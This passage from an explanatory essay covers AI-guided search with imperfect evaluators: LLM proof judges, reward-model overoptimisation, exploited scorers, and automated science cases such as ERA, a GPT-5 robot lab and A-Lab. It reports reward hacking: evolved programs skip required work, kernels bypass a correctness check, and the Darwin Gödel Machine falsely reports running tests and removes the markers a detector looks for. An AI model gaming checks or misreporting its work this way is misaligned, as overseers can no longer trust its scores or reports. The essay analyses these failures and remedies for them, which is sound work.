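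Overall this is a good result for judges. A long search improved real proofs without any exact evaluator, and the judges' total was only two points too high. Strictness explains some of the success. Moshkov and colleagues compared several combinations of judges on 300 proofs, accepting a proof only if every judgment gave it full marks:

| Judges | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
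|---|---|---|
| General model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Model trained on worked examples | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| General model and worked-examples model | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement-learning and worked-examples models | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The worked-examples model accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning model rejected six of them and the general model only two, so the benefit of a second judge depended on whether its mistakes differed from the first judge's. The rates probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because the three-company jury decided which proofs were wrong, and any errors that both the jury and the judges missed would not be counted.

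The system can tolerate rejecting 81% of correct proofs because it keeps rejected proofs in the pool and can revise them, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Even the strictest rule failed once on the practice problems, accepting a proof that a simple counterexample refutes. The general model had also given that proof full marks every time.

### When a judge can guide a search

A language model judge is most useful when people can list what they want and the judge can check each item. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), a model compared different ways of testing AI agents. It agreed with human experts on 97.5% of ratings of whether a test measured something relevant, but on only 50% of ratings of the quality of the plan behind the test. A list can also leave out what matters. Many bad research ideas would meet the ten requirements that someone could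 easily write down as common to all good ones.

Published accuracy figures for judges can be misleading here, because the judge is often given the answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, but it was comparing each finding with evidence of a known flaw. Grayzel (2026) found in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* that cheap models grade olympiad proofs about as well as expensive ones when they have a correct proof and a marking scheme, neither of which is available in a search for something new.

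The judge should also make different mistakes from the proposer. OpenAI's o3 was 92% accurate at checking proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro but 81% accurate at checking its own, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). The o3 proofs weren't much harder to check, since Gemini was 89% accurate on them and 91% accurate on its own proofs. So only some models are worse at judging their own work, and it makes sense to measure this before choosing a judge. A model from another company is a reasonable first choice, but it may still share the proposer's errors, as the olympiad jury shows.

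Some mistakes are likely to fool many judges at once. Expert referees for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) found that AI proofs often covered the routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Such proofs look careful, so a search guided by a judge that rewards the appearance of care will favor them.

Finally, people have to run real tests on enough of the approved candidates to allow for the judge's error rate. If 6.5% of approved candidates are good, as in the Erdős sweep, 50 tests will find about three. That is worthwhile if each test takes an hour and a success is worth years of work, but if there is only enough money for five tests, they will probably find none. People can estimate the share of good candidates from a small first batch, and add a few low-ranked candidates to check the ranking.

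## How far a flawed score can be pushed

A search that selects candidates by score picks some that are good and some whose scores are too high. Under some kinds of scoring error, a longer search keeps finding better candidates, though more slowly than the scores suggest, while under others, quality starts to fall as the scores keep rising. People often sum up the problem with Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," but the law is too imprecise for planning a search because it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

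### What noise costs

In the simplest case, true quality varies among candidates along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score adds independent noise, also bell-shaped, with standard deviation s. The search scores N candidates once each and keeps the top one. Three steps give the winner's expected quality:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²).
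2. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The winning score is then m(N) × √(1 + s²) on average.
3. Quality supplies 1 part in 1 + s² of the variance in the scores, and on average it supplies the same share of a candidate's lead over the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this.

Multiplying the winning score by that share gives

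expected true quality of the winner = m(N)/√(1 + s²)

and Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, states the same result for language-model search. For 1,000 candidates, m is about 3.24. If s = 1, the winner scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. If s = 3, it scores about 10.2 and is worth 1.0. So the noisier the score, the better the winner looks and the worse it is.

Trying more candidates helps little. With s = 3, even a million candidates would raise the winner's worth to only about 1.5. Measuring each candidate repeatedly works much better. With a budget of 1,000 measurements, scoring 50 candidates 20 times each cuts the noise from 3 to about 0.67. The winner is then worth about 1.9, nearly twice as much as the winner from scoring 1,000 candidates once each.

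### When more search makes things worse

This kind of noise never makes a longer search harmful, because m(N) keeps growing, however slowly. Systematic error can. Suppose that the score is exact except for one loophole. One candidate in 1,000 exploits it, scores 10 and is really worth −5. The expected true quality of the winner is then as follows:

| Candidates | Exact score | Noise, s = 1 | Noise, s = 3 | Exact score with a loophole |
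|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | −5.0 |

With ten candidates, the loophole makes almost no difference. A trial run of 100 candidates would find it less than one time in ten, but a search of 10,000 is almost certain to find it.

Systematic error can also build up gradually, as it did with the surrogate for the fluorescent protein. Gao and colleagues give the example of a score that keeps rising with answer length because longer answers were better throughout its training data.

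### A curve with a peak

Gao and colleagues measured the gradual kind of failure in language models. They worked with reward models, which are surrogates trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so they treated the preferences of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as correct and trained smaller reward models on them. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, a small reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the large one scored that answer.

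They needed a measure of how hard the selection had pushed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the distribution that the language model started with. For picking the best of n, it is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises at first, peaks at d = a/2b with a value of a²/4b, and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the true score well.

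They attribute the a term mainly to useful selection, minus the effect of noise, and the b term mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Because d grows slowly with n, the gain declines slowly after its peak. The value of d is about 1.2 for the best of 10, 1.9 for the best of 100 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. If the peak came at 100 answers, picking from 10,000 would still keep about three quarters of the maximum gain, and the gain would not fall to zero until about 5 million. So someone who picks once from a fixed pool has a wide margin for error.

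Evolutionary search probably moves away from its starting point faster than a single round of selection does, because each round starts from the last round's winners. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, but they did test reinforcement learning, in which each training step similarly starts from the model that the previous step produced. The divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas it grows only with the logarithm of n when picking the best of n. The true score also followed a different curve, R = d(a − b log d).

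The study's averages may hide grading mistakes, as one of its examples suggests. The question was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Out of 10 answers, the reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and scored nearly four times as high, but the large model graded it below average. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the large model graded above the sponge. That last grade is presumably a mistake, but the study could not count such mistakes because it treated the large model's grades as correct.

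### What later work adds to the curve

The same rise and fall in quality has appeared beyond the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for answer length, the most obvious bias in the score, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

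The original study left open how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, they prove that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Intuitively, comparisons can identify good answers only among those that people have compared. Once selection has used up that information, selecting harder adds nothing. The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

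They tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, treating a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. It explained about 95–99% of the variation in the peak gains. For the smallest reward models, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but under both formulas the returns from more data diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. This is a reason for anyone building a surrogate to spend part of the budget on real tests of the top-scoring candidates instead of spending it all on training data.

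### Errors with heavy tails

The formulas for noise assumed a bell curve, on which extreme errors are very rare. Some errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on any curve whose tail shrinks exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can remove the benefit of selection entirely.

Suppose a score U is the sum of a candidate's true quality V and an independent error X, and a search accepts only candidates that score above some very high threshold. If X follows a bell curve, a very high score is a sign of quality, because a moderately high V plus a moderately high X is much more likely than one enormous X. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, the most likely explanation for a very high score is one enormous error. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the accepted candidates then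 falls back to the average of all candidates.

Limiting how far a model diverges from its starting point doesn't solve this. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score's error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point and being no more useful. It only has to produce an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. But when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, allowing more divergence can make true quality arbitrarily high.

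Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But their reassuring result assumes that error and quality are independent, which they doubt. Li points out that the threshold result covers candidates that score above a rising threshold, and that nobody has proved the matching statement for the best of N.

Errors may be less of a problem in reward models than in program evaluators. A bug in a timing test can make a program look a hundred times faster than it is, and the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve got impossibly high scores from faulty estimates of an area. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this kind of failure. But candidates above the bound can't be ranked, and an exploit that reaches it will still tie with the best real solutions.

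### Pass-or-fail checks that let mistakes through

Many evaluators only accept or reject an answer. If such an evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, a model can keep trying until one passes, and more attempts can only help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied evaluators that sometimes accept wrong answers.

Say that a model's attempts at a problem are right with probability c and that the check accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

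c/(c + (1 − c)f)

and the number of attempts doesn't appear in it. With f = 5%, an accepted answer is right about 95% of the time if the model succeeds on half its attempts, 51% if it succeeds on one in 20, and 2% if it succeeds on one in 1,000. Trying longer makes it likelier that some answer passes, but no likelier that the answer is right. This is the same arithmetic that produced so many wrong approvals among Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems.

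Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They checked programs with its standard tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote incorrect programs that passed the standard tests. One program meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, and the standard tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models would have stayed below the accuracy that GPT-4o reached with one attempt.

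When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

The models are old, but people mostly use search on problems where c is tiny even for current models, and on those problems the ceiling stays low unless f is tiny too. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the shortfall depends on the generator's coverage as well as the checker's errors, so a better checker doesn't help if the generator never proposes a good answer.

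### Loops that build on lucky winners

The results so far mostly concern a single round of selection. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops that propose a change, keep it if it scores better and repeat. In the main experiments, a Qwen model rewrote its own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. Each loop scored its rewrites on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 test items, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 items that no loop used.

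The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above true accuracy with 16 items, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. Scoring the same answers on the same 16 items again would give the same result, so an unlucky choice of items acts like systematic error for as long as the loop uses them, even though it averages out over a larger set. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting, so a loop that relied on its scores also had many chances to accept a harmful change.

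Hu and Tang found the same inflation in two existing prompt optimisers. With 16 items, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on one task, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, the scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

A search can find a better prompt even when its reported gain is wrong. On that first task, GEPA's real gain was about 19 points whether it used 16 items or 256, partly because the smaller set left more of the budget for trying ideas. In the simpler loops, the larger set raised real gains on question classification from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one model, but made no clear difference on mathematics. Noise is therefore easier to tolerate when the goal is only to find a better prompt, and not to measure the improvement.

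Li tried to predict what noise does to the search itself. The theory is about loops that score the parent and the child afresh, on the same random sample of m test cases, each time they compare them. In the long run, a program of quality f should turn up in proportion to

(how often editing without selection would produce it) × e^(βf)

where β is the strength of selection. It is approximately

β = 1.6 × √m/τ

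and τ measures how much the difference between parent and child varies from one test case to the next. Quadrupling the number of test cases therefore doubles the strength of selection. Li derived this formula and then checked it by simulating comparisons between parents and children from editing without selection. On bin packing, selection was between 0.98 and 2.11 times as strong as the formula gives. The derivation assumes small edits and a kind of statistical balance between changes in one direction and the other, and language models may not satisfy either condition.

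In the tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote rules for packing items into bins or planning a travelling salesman's route. Li recorded each prediction before the search began. More test cases led to better programs in six of seven settings. Li calls this only a sanity check, since any theory would predict that less noise helps.

The theory's predicted values were wrong. On bin packing, search achieved 62–88% of the predicted gain when the models edited existing programs, and 109–119% when they wrote new ones. In a later test on prompts, one group of searches gained about six times as much as predicted. The theory therefore gives a reasonable idea of which direction to adjust a search, but it is too inaccurate to forecast the final result.

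Searches that started from different programs still scored at different levels after 300 steps, so a score that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the search has found the best it can.

Li also compared re-scoring with storing each program's score when the search accepts it, as the program databases in systems like FunSearch do. A stored score that was high by chance stays high. With one test case per comparison, the final stored score overstated quality by about three times the real benefit of using 64 test cases instead of one. In the second half of the run, the searches that stored scores accepted no new programs because none could beat a score inflated by luck, while the searches that re-scored accepted about eight each. This was a single exploratory experiment on one task, and the programs ended up about equally good either way. Re-scoring makes no difference if the evaluator has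 no randomness.

### How searches have gamed their scores

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026, *Evolution or Illusion?*) came across a loophole while studying whether it is better to run one long search or many short ones. They ran three search methods 40 times each on several tasks. One task, from Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible.

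A method called AdaEvolve produced a program that scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The evaluator checked that the schedule contained no repeated or invalid entries, but not that it included every transaction. OpenEvolve's best program skipped transactions less obviously, dropping about 45 from one of three workloads and completing the other two.

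Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. Someone who made three runs, already more than usual, would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. The two runs also distorted the comparison between methods. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766. If both exploits scored about the same, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, and AdaEvolve would rank last on that average.

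The Japanese company Sakana AI had a more public failure. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's chips. The company claimed that these kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard software. Outside programmers soon tried them, and one programmer measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results and be rewarded for speed without doing the work.

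Both of these loopholes were already in the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Sakana developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia, went further and disabled a check. The agent rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. Its developers noticed that it sometimes falsely reported having run tests. They asked it to reduce this behaviour and scored it with a detector that looked for certain markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to.

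Hu and Tang mention that the Darwin Gödel Machine tests new versions on progressively larger sets of tasks. This is a sensible guard against lucky scores, but it can't protect a detector that the agent can switch off.

### Signs that a score has gone wrong

None of these signs is conclusive, but each is a reason to stop and look:

- The score jumps suddenly. AdaEvolve's did, but so do the scores of some real discoveries, such as OpenEvolve's load-balancing program.
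- The result beats a known limit, such as a mathematical bound or the speed at which a chip can read its memory.
- The winner does less work than the task requires. The missing transactions are one example, and the program that saved money by not sending some of the data is another.
- The gain shrinks or vanishes on a held-out test.
- The score keeps rising while real measurements level off or fall.

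New test items show when a high score was due to luck, as they did for Hu and Tang. But they would not have exposed the problem with the transaction scheduler, because the same incomplete check would have passed it on a new workload too. Catching a loophole requires a different evaluator, preferably one that other people wrote, or a direct measurement of the outcome that the score is meant to estimate.

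### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy for noise is more measurement, especially of the finalists. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh items took a tenth of the resources used by the search and removed the average exaggeration. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The fresh items also have to stay out of the search, because using them to choose between candidates makes them part of the score.

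Hu and Tang tested three ways of demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change: a standard significance test, a rule that confirmed each winner on a second set of items, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs. None reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. On question classification, the significance test rejected so many good changes that it lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement.

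When the error is systematic, people can stop the search early. The formula for the peak is little help in choosing when to stop, because a and b are unknown for a new problem. It is more practical to run real tests on the leading candidates after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 proposals and stop when the results no longer improve. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce a better result for the same divergence.

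Refitting the score to fresh data lets a search go further. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predicted that if k rounds of refitting divide the distance d equally, the final true score rises by b × d × log k. Going from one round to four should therefore help as much as going from four to 16. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Refitting also does not reduce the damage from ordinary noise. Janus refits its predictors on a similar principle.

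Closing a loophole requires repairing the evaluator, and each repair covers only the loophole that somebody has found. Oved and colleagues screened out invalid programs and known tricks before comparing the methods, but their screening missed the transaction loophole. A check that works for 1,000 proposals may fail at 100,000 because a longer search is more likely to find rare exploits, so it makes sense to inspect the winners again whenever the budget grows. The evaluator, its logs and its test data should also be kept where the programs under test can't read or change them. This would have protected the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector, but it doesn't fix an incomplete check.

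Reading the winning program is often the easiest safeguard, at least while programs are short. Anyone who looked at AdaEvolve's schedule would have seen that it contained a single transaction. The fault in OpenEvolve's program was harder to catch because its schedules were complete for two of the three workloads, so a reader who checked only one schedule would probably have approved it.

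## Laboratory science: when the evaluator is an experiment

Scientists usually test a prediction by doing an experiment. A search can score programs on how well they predict the results of past experiments. It can also send its proposals to a robot laboratory and use the measurements as scores. For some questions, nobody knows in advance what to measure, so AI agents can only suggest what people should investigate.

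### Predicting results that already exist

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system for "scorable tasks". In a scorable task, the goal is to write a program that does as well as possible on a measurable standard, such as forecasting hospital admissions with the smallest error. The data already exist, so the search doesn't require new experiments.

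ERA keeps every program it has scored and can return to any of them. At each step it picks the one with the highest priority, where

priority = rank + (c/n) × √N/(1 + v)

Here rank is higher for better programs, c is a constant, n is the number of programs so far, v is the number of visits this program has had, and N is the number all the programs have had together. ERA counts a visit to a program whenever it builds on that program or one of its descendants. The second term favours rarely visited programs, which lets the search leave a line of work that has stopped improving. A language model then rewrites the chosen program. The prompt can include a research idea, such as a summary of a published method or a suggestion for combining two methods.

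The team tried ERA on six kinds of problem:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine single-cell gene data from different sources | 40 of 87 methods beat the whole public leaderboard, the best by 14% |
| Forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions | Average error score of 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast |
| Forecast time series in 28 varied datasets | Beat the whole May 2025 leaderboard, using a separate program for each dataset |
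| Label satellite images, predict zebrafish brain activity, solve difficult integrals | Expert-level on all three |

The gene-data result is the most convincing. Single-cell measurements differ between laboratories for both technical and biological reasons, and the task is to remove only the technical differences. ERA searched on one dataset, and the team then scored the winning programs on six others with about 1.75 million cells in total. The best program corrected the data with one published method before passing them to another. The published version of the second method also improved when the team added the same correction, so the gain didn't depend on a quirk of ERA's code. Combining published methods was also the best source of ideas. Of 55 combinations, 29 beat the leaderboard, compared with one of 12 ideas from Google's Co-Scientist.

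The COVID-19 result needs more caution. For each forecast, ERA chose a model by its performance over the previous six weeks, which is a fair procedure. But the team ran ERA after most of the season was over, using data available on 1 May 2025. Health agencies often revise recent hospital figures, so ERA may have had cleaner data than the teams that forecast live. Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 ERA models beat the official forecast, but that comparison covers only three weeks of forecasts.

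The loop itself helped. On the gene data and a flu-forecasting task, the team compared 128 steps of ERA with the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same language model. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, which covered five models. The margin varied a lot. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flu error fell from 92.4 to 72.7, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 85.0 to 84.6.

How useful these scores are depends on what people want from the program. A health agency wants accurate forecasts, so forecast error measures nearly what it cares about. A neuroscientist who predicts the activity of 70,000 neurons in a fish mainly wants to understand the brain, but an accurate program may not explain anything. Aygün and colleagues make a similar distinction between optimising predictive models and genuine discovery, which requires reasoning about theories and causes. They expect rapid progress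 in fields where machines can score solutions.

### A robot laboratory in the loop

No dataset contains the result of mixing chemicals that nobody has mixed before. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robot laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The method uses lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and many salts, sugars and other ingredients. The test protein fluoresces green, so the robots could measure how much of it a mixture had made by how brightly the mixture glowed.

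One round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls.
2. Software rejected any design that the laboratory could not carry out.
3. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow.
4. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what they might mean and designed the next round.

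The six rounds of experiments took six months. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in their results, but 36,000 on more than 580 plates in their discussion. The cost of protein fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and the mixture produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5's choices explain only part of that saving. The published recipe cost $1,676 a litre, and the new one cost about $1,283 ($422 a gram times a yield of 3.04 grams a litre). Most of the $393 difference must come from using less lysate and DNA, because all the other ingredients together cost only about $144 a litre in the old recipe. GPT-5 didn't choose the amounts of lysate and DNA, which the standard protocol kept the same in every mixture. At the old yield, the lower cost per litre alone would have reduced the cost to about $535 a gram. The rest of the saving came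 from the higher yield, which did depend on the choice of mixture.

Even the higher yield had several causes. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. GPT-5 also gained access to the internet, a computer, more detailed data and the paper with the $698 recipe. Results then jumped, but the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The $698 figure comes from the earlier team's published results, so some of the difference could be due to Ginkgo's materials or equipment. A better trial would test the old recipe, GPT-5's recipes and recipes from a standard statistical optimiser side by side, using the same lysate.

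The trial also shows how a laboratory handles noise. At first, results for copies of the same mixture on one plate often varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%. At that level, an average of four copies has a typical error of about 8.5%. With thousands of mixtures in a round, some would still have reached the top by luck, so it was important that the team retested the top mixtures.

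Every score in this search was a real measurement, but still a proxy, because the search tested mixtures in small plates and the $422 figure comes from larger tubes. Yields are much higher in the tubes, probably because more oxygen gets in. The mixture that cost $422 a gram in tubes made only 0.29 grams per litre in plates, while another that cost $466 a gram in tubes made 0.78. All six mixtures the team lists beat the published recipe in tubes, so the plates were good enough to find improvements but not to rank the best mixtures.

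The fluorescent protein also served as a proxy for other proteins. When the team used one of its best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, six were detectable on a standard gel and nine in a more sensitive test. Someone who needs a particular protein may have to run another search for a mixture that makes it.

For the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist graded the designs before the robots ran them. The best mixtures came from both high-graded and low-graded designs, and results kept improving in two later rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues did not settle whether the grades were useful, but the trial gives no reason to rely on such a judge when a robot can run the test instead.

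OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. Automation clearly increased the number of tests here, but there were still only six rounds in six months. Six 20-hour reactions take five days, so the rest of the time presumably went on preparing materials, fixing problems, waiting for equipment and running plates in batches. The problem was also unusually convenient because, unlike a study in mice, each test is tiny, takes less than a day and produces a glow that a machine can read.

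### When software misreads the measurement

A brighter glow nearly always means more protein. Many measurements are harder to interpret, and the best-known case of misinterpretation comes from A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

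The targets were crystals that computer calculations predicted would be stable. A-Lab chose a recipe, mixed and heated the powders, and shone X-rays at the product. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated how much of the product was the target. If the product contained too little of the target, A-Lab tried another recipe.

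In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray patterns and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One of the main problems was that the predictions ignored disorder. The predicted crystals had each kind of atom in its own fixed positions, but in real crystals, similar metals often share positions at random. The disordered version can have a very similar X-ray pattern, and in many of these cases chemists already knew about that version. Software that looks for the predicted crystal may therefore report a match when the robots have made a known material.

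The A-Lab team replied that a person could have analysed the patterns more carefully, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days, which is an achievement, but the dispute was about whether the automated analysis could recognise a new material.

This was a systematic error, so repeating the experiment wouldn't have exposed it. The error also affects the search, because a false success stops the laboratory from trying other recipes for that target. Anyone who builds an evaluator around an instrument therefore also has to test the software that interprets the instrument's output, for instance on known materials that resemble the target. Experts should also check a sample of the successes, preferably with a different kind of measurement.

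### Agents propose and people test

Biologists looking for unknown molecular machinery can't easily define a score for it, because they don't know what it will look like. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding from such a search. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA.

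*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search in which people asked Claude to look through public databases for interesting and uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026). They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

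One agent read a stretch of viral DNA as plain text and noticed that it contained repeats. Nobody had told the agents to look for repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems before writing its report. The repeats are part of a system called ART, which consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene next to it and a row of 3 to 21 repeats.

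Human scientists led the follow-up. Their experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNA molecules. Other researchers had earlier measured these RNAs in a virus that infects staphylococcus bacteria, where they made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The Anthropic team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. The system lacks the genes for the proteins that cut DNA in CRISPR systems.

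Much of the dispute is about how new the finding is and who deserves credit for it. A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described such an enzyme and a neighbouring stretch of DNA that encodes no protein, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that unpublished work from his doctoral research described essentially the same finding.

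Mestre had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic has said it did not train the model on users' conversations.

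Outside biologists disagree about how much the agents did. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin stressed that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, so experts were directing the agents. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change, because the agents received a broad request and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Others object that the agents did the easy part. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post in which a biologist wrote that finding odd genes next to repeats is often easy. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

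According to the published account, the agents made the initial observation themselves, without a computed score to guide them. If Mestre's unpublished work did not influence the search, it supports the agents' choice, since a specialist had independently thought the same system worth studying. But Anthropic has announced one finding from the 20 reports, and nobody knows how many of the others, or of the thousands of rejected candidates, would have been as interesting. The case therefore shows that agents can find something worth testing, but not how reliably they do it.

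### A growing queue of untested ideas

If agents can produce promising ideas in a day and each one takes months to investigate, ideas will pile up. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, looked for signs of this in *AI in Science* (2026). They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them about seven hours a week. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, and reports these answers:

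| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Their backlog of untested hypotheses is growing | 41% |
| Their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of the work | 44% |
| They spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI output | 88% |
| They spend more than a quarter of it on checking | Nearly half |

The last two rows cover only researchers who save time with AI. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters, so most of these researchers still save time overall. Nearly a quarter of researchers said their main constraint was now physical experiments or data collection, rising to closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

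These answers fit the view that checking is the bottleneck, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers estimated their own savings and backlogs. A backlog can also grow while a laboratory makes more discoveries than before, because it grows whenever ideas arrive faster than tests. The study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses. If most are poor, little is lost by leaving them untested, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

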